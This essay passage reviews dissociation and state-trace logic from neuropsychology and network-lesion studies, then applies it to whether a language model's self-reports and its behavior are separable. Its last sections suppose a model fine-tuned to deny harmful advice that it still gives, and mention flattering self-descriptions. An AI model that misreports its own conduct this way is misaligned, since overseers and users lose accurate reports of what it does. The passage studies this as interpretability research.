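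Dunn and colleagues go further and argue that a dissociation has no value as evidence by itself. When one score changes and the other stays the same, the result is on the border between a positive and a negative association. A slight shift in the unchanged score would make the result either compatible or incompatible with a single process, depending on the direction of the shift. On this view, a hundred dissociations that each fit one curve provide no more support for separate systems than one does.

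But a single curve does not show that a dissociation is absent. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes reanalyzed 28 category-learning studies in 2019, found that almost all of the results fitted a monotonic curve, and concluded that many of the reported dissociations disappeared. Ashby and Bamber prove that such a curve excludes double dissociations but is compatible with single ones, and all 28 studies had tested predictions of single dissociations. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes wrote in *State-trace analysis*, a 2020 reply to earlier criticism by Ashby, that the method is an advance on existing methods but not the final arbiter between theories.

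Nor does a single curve show that there is only one process. Dunn and colleagues list three ways in which several processes can produce one:

- The interventions may affect only one of the processes.
- The interventions may move all of the processes together, as when researchers simply train a network for longer on the same data.
- The two measures may combine the processes in the same way.

An example of the last is a test in which people report whether they saw a faint light, which is present on half the trials. If $q$ is the proportion of lights they report minus the false-alarm rate, the proportion of correct answers is $(1+q)/2$. Plotting that proportion against $q$ gives a straight line however many processes are at work.

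### Counting quantities without finding systems

Ashby (2014) objected in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool* that researchers were using the method to argue about the number of cognitive systems, when its purpose was to identify data that variation in a single parameter could explain. Dunn and colleagues largely agreed with him about systems, noting that psychologists have no settled definition of a cognitive system.

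Ashby and Bamber illustrate the difficulty with a cannon. Someone fires it repeatedly, varying the amount of powder, the weight of the ball and the angle of the barrel, and records each ball's maximum height, time in the air and distance travelled. Without air resistance, the ball's initial speed and angle determine all three results. A state-trace analysis would correctly find two varying quantities. But one person could say that the flight is a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another could count two processes, one that sets the speed and one that sets the direction. A third could also count two, but divide the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not.

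They also show how to turn two systems into one without changing any score. Suppose two separate systems produce scores $x$ and $y$. Define

$$\theta_1 = x + y, \qquad \theta_2 = x - y$$

so that $x = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$ and $y = (\theta_1 - \theta_2)/2$. A model with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can produce every pair of scores that the two systems could. Yet by Ashby and Bamber's definition it is a single system, because changing either parameter alone changes both scores. If $x = 80$ and $y = 20$, then $\theta_1 = 100$ and $\theta_2 = 60$. Raising $\theta_1$ to 110 moves the scores to 85 and 25.

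Ashby and Bamber make an exception for cases where one score changes and the other stays exactly the same, which they say a single system cannot produce. This is true only if each intervention changes a single parameter. Raising both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by 10 moves the scores from 80 and 20 to 90 and 20, which is a perfect dissociation.

Even a very small neural network can produce more than one curve. In *State-Trace Analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) trained networks with 20 hidden units to predict the next symbol in sequences made up of two symbols. In some sequences the third symbol of each group of three matched the first, and in others it was the other symbol. They plotted learning of one kind of sequence against learning of the other during training, at two learning rates, which determine how much the weights change after each error.

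The two learning rates gave two curves, although Yeates and colleagues had expected the faster learners to move along the same curve more quickly. A simpler network with one trainable layer and no feedback loop gave a single line, which accounted for 99.4% of the variance. Most psychologists would still call the first network a single system, but the researchers suggest that its learning rate had different effects on the two layers of weights and on the loop that fed earlier activity back in.

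The gap between the curves was also small. One straight line accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the first network's scores, and adding the learning rate raised this to 98.1%. The improvement was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.001$), which is strong evidence that a single quantity doesn't fully explain the scores.

### Why rejection is cheap in a language model

A reversed association would refute only the hypothesis that a single number determines both a language model's self-report score and its behavior score. A model has thousands of activation dimensions, and nobody seriously proposed that one number determines everything it does and everything it says about itself. Its self-reports and behavior could both depend on one representation of harmfulness and still show a reversed association, because each can also depend on the topic, the wording of the question and the format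 of the answer.

A reversed association could also appear when the two scores depend almost entirely on the same quantity. Suppose a self-report score equals $u$ and a behavior score equals $u + 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are two quantities in the activations. The original model has $u = 0$ and $v = 0$, so it scores 0 on both. One fine-tuned copy has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$ and scores 5 on both. Another has $u = 5.1$ and $v = -2$ and scores 5.1 on self-report and 4.9 on behavior. The three models form a reversed association, although fine-tuning moved both scores by about 5 and the copies differ by only 0.1 on each score, in opposite directions. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, so they could detect a difference that small. To judge how separate the mechanisms are, they would need to know how far one score can move while the other stays the same.

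A single curve would be more surprising, because a network can vary in so many ways. Dunn and colleagues recommend testing such a result with different interventions, since several processes are unlikely to keep changing together by chance. If self-reports and behavior stayed on the same monotonic curve after training on many unrelated datasets, that would be good evidence of a real bottleneck between training and the two scores.

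## Double dissociations in networks without separate modules

Psychologists cannot directly observe modules in a patient's brain, so they have no simple way to check what they infer from a double dissociation. Researchers can test this kind of inference on artificial networks, because the builders know every connection. They can train one network to do two tasks, damage copies of it, and see whether the copies' scores suggest separate modules even though none were built in.

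Most of these experiments used small networks that read words aloud or form past tenses. Each unit in such a network adds up the signals it receives, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Hidden units lie between the input and the output. Researchers usually imitate an injury by removing some units or connections after training.

### Opposite deficits in one reading network

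Of two patients with reading disorders, PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Differing amounts of damage to a single resource cannot explain this pattern, because each patient outperformed the other on one kind of word.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, built a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning. It has 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten hidden units in between. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units. When the network reads a word, the connections from the letters produce a rough version of the meaning, which the clean-up loop then refines. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words and gave the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

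In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) removed connections from this network. Removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired its reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words have rich meanings, which help the clean-up loop correct a poor first version of the meaning. The network can therefore still read these words when the early connections are damaged, but it reads them worse than abstract words when the loop itself is damaged.

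Both pathways take part in reading both concrete and abstract words, so neither is a module for one kind of word. One could still defend the traditional inference by pointing out that the two pathways do different work and the double dissociation correctly revealed a difference between them.

Another of Plaut's findings undermines this defense. Random damage to either pathway could produce either kind of deficit, according to *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* (Malharin and Magnuson, 2023). Two copies of the network could lose the same number of connections from the same pathway and still show opposite deficits. Plaut warned that this variability makes studies of single patients hard to interpret.

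Malharin and Magnuson then tried a simpler network, in which units for speech sounds connect directly to units for meaning, which also connect to one another. They trained ten copies on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Damage between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every level of severity. Damage among the meaning units impaired only concrete words, so only this second kind of damage produced a characteristic deficit.

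### The tails of a bell curve

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, studied whether chance alone could produce double dissociations. Their network turned the sounds of a one-syllable word into the sounds of its plural or past tense. It had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units. They trained it on 2,280 nouns, 26 of them irregular, and 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular. Then they damaged it in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of the connections.

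The scores on each kind of word formed a lopsided bell curve. Most of the damaged networks were moderately impaired, a few hardly at all and a few severely. Scores on different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some networks did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. All were copies of the same network with the same proportion of connections removed. Juola and Plunkett compare the situation to that of a neurologist in an emergency ward, who sees many unremarkable head injuries and writes up the rare unusual ones.

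Part of this scatter probably arises because the test was short. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun was worth five percentage points, and a network that happened to lose four of them dropped by 20 points.

Plunkett and Bandelow ran a larger version in 2006, which Davies reports in detail. They made 13,720 damaged copies of a single network, each missing a random 1% of its connections. On their strictest definition, a copy was intact on a task if it kept at least 95% of its normal performance and impaired if it kept 50% or less. By this standard, 126 copies were intact on regular verbs and impaired on irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. The probability that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore

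$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 0.0000013$$

or about 1.3 in a million. Chance can produce a strict double dissociation in a single network, but it does so very rarely, and one of the two patterns is more than a hundred times rarer than the other.

### What changes in larger networks

In a small network, a few connections can matter so much that each behaves like a module. In an extreme example from *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. After training, they removed single parts of the network.

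| Part removed | Errors on rule-following strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Losing a single connection was enough to produce a dissociation in either direction, even though the network had twice as many hidden units as it needed. Each of these connections had a large influence on the output, but Bullinaria and Chater found no function that any of them performed on its own.

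In a follow-up in 1995, they found that the double dissociations disappeared as they made the networks larger, leaving only single dissociations, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria explains this by looking at the total signal that reaches an output unit. Suppose the unit should be on, and is on whenever its total is above zero. If the total is 3, with +9 from one hidden unit and −6 from another, losing the first unit changes the total to −6 and causes an error. If a hundred hidden units each contribute a small amount, losing a random tenth of them lowers the total by roughly a tenth, whichever ones they are. The effect then depends on the amount of damage, and the items whose totals are closest to zero fail first.

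Irregular items tend to be close to the threshold because of how the network learns. In a reading network, practice on "dint" also improves "tint", because both words call for similar changes to the weights, but practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Regular words therefore reinforce one another and end up far from the threshold, while practice on an irregular word's neighbors works against it. The network generally keeps the words it learned first longer than the others.

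Bullinaria estimates that this averaging needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. Juola and Plunkett's network may have been too small. They also damaged it at the point in training when it made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive then. At that point, slight damage would have been enough to make it get many more words wrong.

Bullinaria thinks that Plaut's apparent counterexample is only a disagreement about terminology. Each of the two pathways contributes more to one kind of word than to the other, so damage to each has its own typical effect, and the remaining question is whether to call the pathways modules. He suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the term. His argument explains why damage to different pathways has different effects, but not why damage to the same pathway can produce opposite deficits. A few influential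 connections were probably responsible for those deficits, because the network's layers were small, with ten units each.

### Frequency and other confounds

Virginia Marchman's past-tense network, published in 1993, seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater more directly, because damage impaired its regular verbs more than its irregular ones. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, and frequent practice also moves an item away from the threshold. Bullinaria reproduced her result by making irregular items 20 times as common, and he argues that she mistook an effect of frequency for one of regularity.

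His simulations also weakened his earlier conclusion. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly affected regular items and heavy damage mostly affected irregular ones. He removed hidden units from some copies of the network and connections from others. By choosing how much to remove, he obtained a double dissociation in which each copy did better than the other on one kind of item. So a large, fully distributed network can also produce the strong pattern, but only if the experimenter balances frequency against regularity and uses two kinds of damage that act at different rates.

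Such a balance can arise naturally. Rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of a language, so most surviving irregular words are common. Language models may have a similar confound, since their training data probably contains far more examples of assistants doing tasks than of assistants describing their own tendencies. If fine-tuning changes one of these abilities more easily than the other, the difference could reflect how much training the model had on each.

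Even in a large network, a double dissociation doesn't imply separate modules if the two deficits have different kinds of cause. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network on regular and irregular past tenses, and without any impairment it got all of them right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. When they instead kept every connection and impaired only the training data, by hiding the regular ending in 60% of the examples, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right.

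Changing a single number in a network can produce a double dissociation. Kello and colleagues, whose work Davies summarizes, trained a network and then multiplied the total input to its hidden units by a constant called the gain. With low gain, the network handled new items better than irregular ones, and with high gain it did the reverse. The argument about a single resource does not apply to gain, because more gain is not always better.

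### What patients can reveal about an architecture

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, argues against inferring separate modules from a double dissociation, using an example that doesn't involve networks. One athlete has blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. Each performs badly in the event that caused the blisters but fairly well in the other, because the two events put pressure on different parts of the hand. An observer who couldn't see the athletes' bodies might conclude that the events depend on different motor systems, when both use almost the whole body.

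Two tasks that normally make equal use of the same parts can also show a double dissociation if they differ in which damaged parts can be replaced. Suppose that people normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. An injured right hand ruins their writing, but they can pick fruit with the left. Injured legs prevent them from picking fruit, but they can write sitting down. Chater still thinks that data from patients can be valuable, and that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it.

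Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asks more generally whether any method could work out the architecture from patients, however many there were. He treats an architecture as a diagram of modules and connections, and a patient as a copy of the diagram with some parts missing. He counts a method as successful if it eventually reaches the right diagram and keeps it, even if the researcher never knows that this has happened.

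If damage is all or nothing, such methods can distinguish many architectures. Suppose that saying heard words, saying printed words, writing heard words and writing printed words all pass through one central module. A patient who can say heard words and write printed ones must have both input channels, both output channels and the central module intact, and so must have all four abilities. A patient who has lost only the ability to say heard words would refute this architecture and support one in which that ability has its own pathway.

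The method fails if modules can be partly damaged. If saying heard words relies on the central module more than any other ability does, mild damage to that module can remove this ability alone. The same patient then fits both architectures. Under these assumptions, Glymour calls identifying modules from patterns of deficits "hopeless" unless researchers have strong independent knowledge of how much each ability relies on each module.

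This obstacle is smaller for artificial networks. Researchers can gradually damage each part of a network and measure which ability fails first. This gives them the information that Glymour found missing in patients. They still have to choose which parts to damage, and that choice matters a great deal.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that these simulations refute any rule for deducing separate modules from a double dissociation, but he denies that neuropsychology ever depended on such a rule. On his account, neuropsychologists used inference to the best explanation. They compared the plausible explanations of their evidence by how probable each was and how much it would explain if true, then chose the one that did best overall. Simulations matter to this inference because they add plausible explanations to the comparison.

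This is a good account of how the inference should work, but it makes researchers' use of it sound better than it was. Teuber's talk of conclusive proof and Shallice's complaint about his colleagues suggest that some researchers did hold the deductive version that critics attacked.

Davies states the effect of a double dissociation $D$ on the choice between a theory with one route, $T_1$, and a theory with two, $T_2$, in terms of Bayes' theorem:

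$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how strongly the evidence favors two routes, and the second measures how plausible the theories were beforehand. In Plunkett and Bandelow's simulation, $P(D \mid T_1)$ is 1.3 in a million. Davies suggests estimating $P(D \mid T_2)$ by applying the same kind of damage to a network with two routes, but gives no figure. If it were one in a thousand, the double dissociation would favor two routes by a factor of about 750.

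That factor is right only if the researchers picked two patients at random. Neuropsychologists search through many patients and publish the striking ones. If one lesion in 13,720 produces the rarer pattern, the chance of finding at least one such case among 10,000 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{13{,}720}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.52$$

and cases of the commoner pattern are almost certain to turn up. A single-route network would then yield a double dissociation about half the time. Since no theory can give the evidence a probability above 1, the factor in favor of two routes would be at most about 2. The rate of the rarer pattern comes from a single damaged copy, so these numbers are rough, but they show how much a search can weaken the evidence.

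How often each pattern occurs is useful evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow's single network produced 126 cases of one pattern for one of the other, and they argue that there is no reason to expect such an imbalance from damage to separate routes. With language models, researchers can repeat the same fine-tuning from different random starting points and report every result. If self-reports change but behavior does not in one run out of fifty, that run is weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

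Frequencies also give Davies a partial answer to Glymour. Davies replies that patient data need not identify the correct architecture, as long as they can support one theory more than another. Glymour considers only which patterns each architecture allows, but two architectures that allow the same patterns may produce them at different rates. If the rates are also the same, the data support both architectures equally, even if the inference is called abductive.

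Chater's athletes example also remains a problem. We would expect a double dissociation from either two separate systems or one shared system with a tiny special part for each task, so it does little to decide between them. Davies himself warns that evidence favoring two routes over one competing account may not favor them over all the others.

Research on reading provides an example of such a dispute. Patient KT read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, while WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. One model explains this with two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. A rival network has a direct route from spelling to sound that can learn every kind of word, and a second route through meaning. On this account, the direct route in patients like KT never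 fully mastered irregular words because the route through meaning helped to read them. However, some patients have an impaired grasp of meaning but read irregular words normally. Defenders of the network attribute this to differences in how much people relied on meaning before their injury, an explanation that critics call circular. Both models can produce the double dissociation, so researchers now argue about other evidence.

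### Separation that lesions to units miss

These simulations all concern the mistake of inferring separate modules where there are none. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss two separable mechanisms because both are spread over the same units.

In a network with two units whose activations are $x$ and $y$, one task might use $x + y$ and another $x - y$. In the state (3, 1), the first task's result is 4 and the second's is 2. Silencing the second unit gives (3, 0), which makes both results 3, and both are wrong. Removing the component along (1, −1) instead gives (2, 2), which leaves the first result at 4 and changes the second to 0. The tasks are perfectly separable, but lesioning units could not reveal this.

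Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into three levels of modularity. They multiply a network's activations $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into one block for each of two tasks and a third for everything else:

$$Q\mathbf{h} = [\mathbf{z}_A, \mathbf{z}_B, \mathbf{z}_{\text{rest}}]$$

At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder units, so each task must have its own units. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may rotate the activation space, as in the example with two units. At the linear level, it may also stretch and skew the space within limits, so the directions for the two tasks need not be at right angles. The blocks then correspond to subspaces, or sets of activation directions. To ablate a subspace, the researchers set its block to zero and convert the result back into ordinary activations.

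Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, trained on 11 simple tasks. Some networks had softplus units, which pass on a large positive total input almost unchanged and reduce a large negative one to nearly zero. Others had tanh units, which squeeze their total input into the range from −1 to 1. Earlier researchers had found specialized groups of units in the softplus networks but not in the tanh ones. Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Their dissociation index is high when ablating each task's subspace harms that task and spares the other.

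| What they ablated | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating units to impair one task damaged the other so much that it revealed no dissociation. A more thorough search for the best sets of units raised the index only to 0.08. Ablating subspaces in the same network produced a clear double dissociation.

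The size of the index matters more than its rise from one level to the next. Reordering units is a special case of an orthogonal map, which is itself a special case of a linear map, so a perfect search at a more permissive level could never do worse. The researchers also optimized each subspace to contain enough information for its own task, so they were searching for the best available separation, which a randomly chosen lesion would be much less likely to find. They tested the ablations on new data, and their control experiments suggest that the method finds existing structure rather than creating it. But the two tasks they chose shared no computational requirements. Self-reports and behavior are a harder case because both require a language model to understand a request and write an answer.

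The study also covers pretrained vision and language models, where the main evidence is weaker. For images, Saha and colleagues looked for one subspace that represents content and another that represents artistic style, then retrieved each image's nearest neighbors in each subspace. In one vision model, after a general linear map, neighbors in the style subspace shared the image's style about 16 times as often as neighbors in the content subspace did. When the units were only reordered, the ratio was 1.1. Similar tests separated grammar from meaning in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

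Retrieval shows that the activations contain the two kinds of information in separable form, but not that removing a subspace would make the model lose one ability and keep the other. Saha and colleagues propose testing this next, for example by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model still recognizes textures but not objects.

If researchers failed to find separate neurons for a language model's self-reports and its behavior, they would learn little about whether the two are separable. Steering and ablation along activation directions avoid this limitation because they act on subspaces rather than individual neurons. To establish a double dissociation, researchers would still have to measure, after each intervention, both what the model says about itself and what it does.

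## One memory signal behind both a report and a performance

A person with amnesia who saw a picture of a guitar a few minutes ago may deny having seen it, yet identify it more easily than a new picture. The denial is a report about the person's past, while the easier identification, called priming, is an effect of that past on performance. Most memory researchers attribute the gap to separate memory systems, but Christopher Berry, David Shanks and their colleagues argue that a single memory signal can produce both results.

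### The case for two memory systems

In *Intact and long-lasting repetition priming in amnesia* (1992), amnesic patients named pictures as quickly as they could and later named the same pictures mixed with new ones. Their priming was normal for at least seven days, although they were severely impaired at recognizing which pictures they had seen. A profoundly amnesic man known as E.P. consistently scored at chance on recognition tests but still showed normal priming.

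On the standard interpretation, recognition depends on an explicit memory system in the medial temporal lobes, the region HM's surgeon operated on. Priming depends on implicit memory systems elsewhere in the cortex, which amnesia leaves intact.

*Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency* (Berry, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) reviews the other evidence for this view. Healthy people recognize a word better if they thought about its meaning when they first saw it, but this has little or no effect on priming. Switching between hearing and seeing a word affects priming but has little effect on recognition. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby, people who had read the word "cold" showed more priming for it than people who had come up with it as the opposite of "hot", but recognized it less well. Patients with damage to the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain,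 had impaired visual priming but intact recognition, which seemed to complete a double dissociation.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Priming scores are usually less reliable than recognition scores, so a real effect on priming is easier to miss. Patients with amnesia also tend to identify everything more slowly, so they have more room to speed up, which can hide a deficit in priming.

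### One strength, two sources of noise

Berry, Shanks and Henson (2008), in *A Single-System Account of the Relationship Between Priming, Recognition, and Fluency*, give each item in a memory test a single strength, $f$, which varies from item to item around an average:

$$f \sim N(\mu, \sigma_f)$$

The average is 0 for new items and $\mu$ for old ones, meaning those the person has studied. To judge whether an item is old, the person uses its strength plus some random noise:

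$$J_r = f + e_r, \qquad e_r \sim N(0, \sigma_r)$$

If $J_r$ exceeds a threshold $C$, the person calls the item old. The time it takes to identify the item depends on the same $f$, but with separate noise:

$$RT = b - sf + e_p, \qquad e_p \sim N(0, \sigma_p)$$

Here $b$ is the average time for a new item and $s$ is the time that each unit of strength saves. Since the noise averages out to zero, old items are identified faster than new ones by $s\mu$ on average. How well the person can tell old items from new ones depends on the gap between their averages relative to the spread:

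$$d' = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_r^2}}$$

Suppose that amnesia has weakened the signal to $\mu = 0.5$, that $J_r$ has a spread of 1, and that each unit of strength saves 100 milliseconds. A patient sees 100 old and 100 new items. The rows below share the same signal and differ only in the threshold and the spread of identification times.

| Threshold | Spread of times | Old items called old | New items called old | Average priming | Standard error of priming |
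|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 ms | 60 | 40 | 50 ms | 14 ms |
| 2.5 | 100 ms | 2 | 1 | 50 ms | 14 ms |
| 0.25 | 500 ms | 60 | 40 | 50 ms | 71 ms |

In the second row, the patient recognizes almost nothing, yet shows clear priming. In the third, recognition is better than chance, but the priming can't be distinguished from noise. Anyone who saw only these two rows might infer that there are two memory systems.

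A high threshold cannot fully explain amnesia, because patients have a low $d'$ and raising the threshold leaves $d'$ unchanged. Berry and colleagues therefore changed the noise. They simulated an earlier study of eight healthy people, three patients with damage to the hippocampus and two with larger medial temporal lesions, one of whom was E.P. They kept $\mu$ at 0.37 for everyone and raised $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$ until simulated recognition matched the observed results.

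| Group | $\sigma_f$ | $\sigma_r$ | $d'$ in the model | $d'$ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Hippocampal damage | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Larger lesions | 0.70 | 1.80 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With $s$ at 1,450 milliseconds, the equations give average priming of about 537 milliseconds in all three groups. The model's recognition in the last group was 53.9% correct, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on a test of ordinary length. Berry and colleagues suggest that E.P. may be such a case. But if his recognition is exactly at chance, $\mu$ is zero and the model predicts no priming.

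The model also explains why people show priming for old items that they fail to recognize. In an experiment with 24 healthy adults, Berry and colleagues found priming of 85 milliseconds overall and 63 milliseconds among items that people had called new. In the model, this happens because an old item can have some strength and still fall short of the threshold for recognition. If the threshold is 1, a person will usually say "new" to both an old item of strength 0.8 and a new item of strength 0.1, but will tend to identify the old one faster.

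### Predictions tested on 24 patients

A model that can be adjusted to fit known results needs a harder test. *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia* (Berry, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) tested 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows severe alcoholism and vitamin deficiency, and 24 healthy people of similar age and estimated IQ. Participants looked at 40 photographs of objects and judged whether each object was larger than a shoebox. A few minutes later, they saw tiny fragments of pictures of the same 40 objects and 40 new ones. Each key press revealed more of the picture, in up to ten steps, and they had to name the object as early as they could. They then saw the whole picture and judged whether it had appeared in the first part.

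The researchers derived three predictions from the model:

1. Patients should have less priming as well as worse recognition.
2. Among old items, those that people call old should be easier to identify than those they call new. The same should hold among new items.
3. Priming should be larger across all items than among items that people call new.

The patients' recognition was much worse than the healthy group's, with a $d'$ of 1.00 against 2.64. Their priming was also weaker, at 0.35 steps against 0.68, but this difference was significant only in a one-tailed test ($p = 0.036$) and became marginal when the researchers excluded participants who had never given at least one of the four combinations of item and answer. The patients' results confirmed the second and third predictions. The healthy group showed the same trends, but none was reliable, perhaps because healthy people made so few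 recognition errors.

The first prediction assumes that amnesia weakens the signal. In the 2008 simulations, amnesia only added noise, which would leave average priming normal. The single-system model can therefore accommodate either intact or reduced priming, depending on the assumption. The second and third predictions are better evidence because they follow under both assumptions, and a model with two unrelated signals does not make them.

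Berry and colleagues also compared how well three models fitted each person's answers. The models had a single signal, two unrelated signals, or two signals that could be correlated. The score they used penalized a model for each adjustable parameter. In the patients, the single-signal model scored better than the unrelated-signals model by 36 points, a large margin, but in the healthy group the difference was only 3. The single-signal model also scored 23 points better than the correlated-signals model in the patients, but only because of the penalty, since the correlated-signals model fitted the answers slightly better. When the researchers pooled each group's data, the single-signal and correlated-signals models were practically tied.

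Fitting the single-signal model to the patients required both a weaker signal and a larger effect of that signal on identification. In the pooled data, each unit of signal strength made identification easier by 0.68 steps in patients and 0.31 in healthy people. If the patients' value had also been 0.31, their priming in the model would have been about 0.21 steps instead of 0.47.

Three of the patients recognized the objects at or near chance, yet their average priming was 0.59 steps, close to the healthy average. A model with two unrelated signals best fitted the data from two of these patients, and a model with a single signal best fitted the data from the third, all by small margins.

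Supporters of separate systems could argue that patients showed less priming because healthy people used explicit memory to guess what the fragments showed. Berry and colleagues think this unlikely because, in similar experiments, healthy people showed no more priming when they knew in advance whether the next item would be old.

### The reverse pattern

The single-signal model does not clearly explain patients with impaired priming and intact recognition. A simple recurrent network built by Annette Kinder and Shanks accounts for these patients better, using one memory representation for both tasks. Kinder and Shanks simulated amnesia as a general weakness in learning and occipital damage as a weakness in visual processing. According to Berry and colleagues, these two deficits and the differences between the tasks were enough to produce the double dissociation. Later studies of similar patients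 did not corroborate the original occipital finding, so there may be less to explain.

Ritchie (2006), in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction*, argues that evidence from amnesia is still relevant to whether there are separate learning systems, despite the simulations and Shanks's other arguments. He is right about the simulations, which add a rival explanation but do not rule out separate systems.

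Results from healthy people are a bigger problem for a single-signal model. Some changes to how people study a word improve recognition and reduce priming, while others affect both in the same direction, a pattern called a reversed association. In *A unitary signal-detection model of implicit and explicit memory*, Berry, Shanks and Henson suggest adding further signals, one for an item's meaning and others for how it looks or sounds. Recognition would usually rely more on the meaning signal and priming more on the others, but either task could use any of them. The model would then no longer have a single signal, but its signals still wouldn't divide into explicit and implicit ones.

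### Blindsight and cautious reporting

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly about what is there, a condition called blindsight. The best-studied of them, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. In some experiments he could tell which way a stimulus was moving almost every time. Most researchers conclude that blindsight is vision without awareness.

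Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients have weak and unusual visual experiences but set a high threshold for saying that they see something. The threshold affects how they answer "Did you see anything?" but has little effect when they have to say which of two intervals contained a stimulus, because they can choose the one with the stronger signal. The patient GY's threshold was about 2 standard deviations above neutral in the yes/no test and about neutral in the two-interval test. With a $d'$ of 2, someone using the higher threshold would report only 16% of stimuli, but the same person would choose the correct interval 92% of the time.

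GY's sensitivity to moving stimuli was consistent across yes-or-no and forced-choice tests once researchers accounted for his threshold for answering yes. With stationary stimuli, he did worse on the yes-or-no tests than his forced choices implied. Phillips attributes this to a threshold that drifted from trial to trial, which makes sensitivity look lower than it is.

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that a threshold may belong to perception itself. On their view, visual activity below a certain level produces no experience, however willing the person is to report one. They cite an experiment that showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on his good side and 3% on his blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, which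 counts against general caution. But his bets there were a less reliable guide to whether his answers were correct.

Both sides accept that a threshold separates the signal from the report, but they disagree about whether the signal is conscious below it. Phillips argues in a later comment, *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, that better measurements alone will not settle this disagreement. We can still ask whether a language model's self-model and behavior policy are separate mechanisms, because that question concerns only which information affects which output.

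### A raised threshold or a missing signal

Suppose again that a single representation of harmfulness affects both a language model's advice and its self-reports. A developer trains the model on conversations in which an assistant denies giving harmful advice. The training could leave the representation unchanged but raise the threshold of harmfulness above which the model reports harm. The model would then keep giving harmful advice but start to deny it, even without a second mechanism. Models' self-descriptions already tend to be flattering, so the threshold may be high even before this training.

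A movable threshold can even produce a reversed association from one representation. Take an original model with a signal of 0 and a threshold of 1, and two fine-tuned copies. If noise has a spread of 1, the models admit to harm at these rates:

| Model | Signal | Threshold | Admits to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| First copy | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second copy | 2 | 3.5 | 7% |

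If behavior gets worse as the signal rises, the first copy behaves worse than the original and self-reports more harm, while the second behaves worse still but self-reports less.

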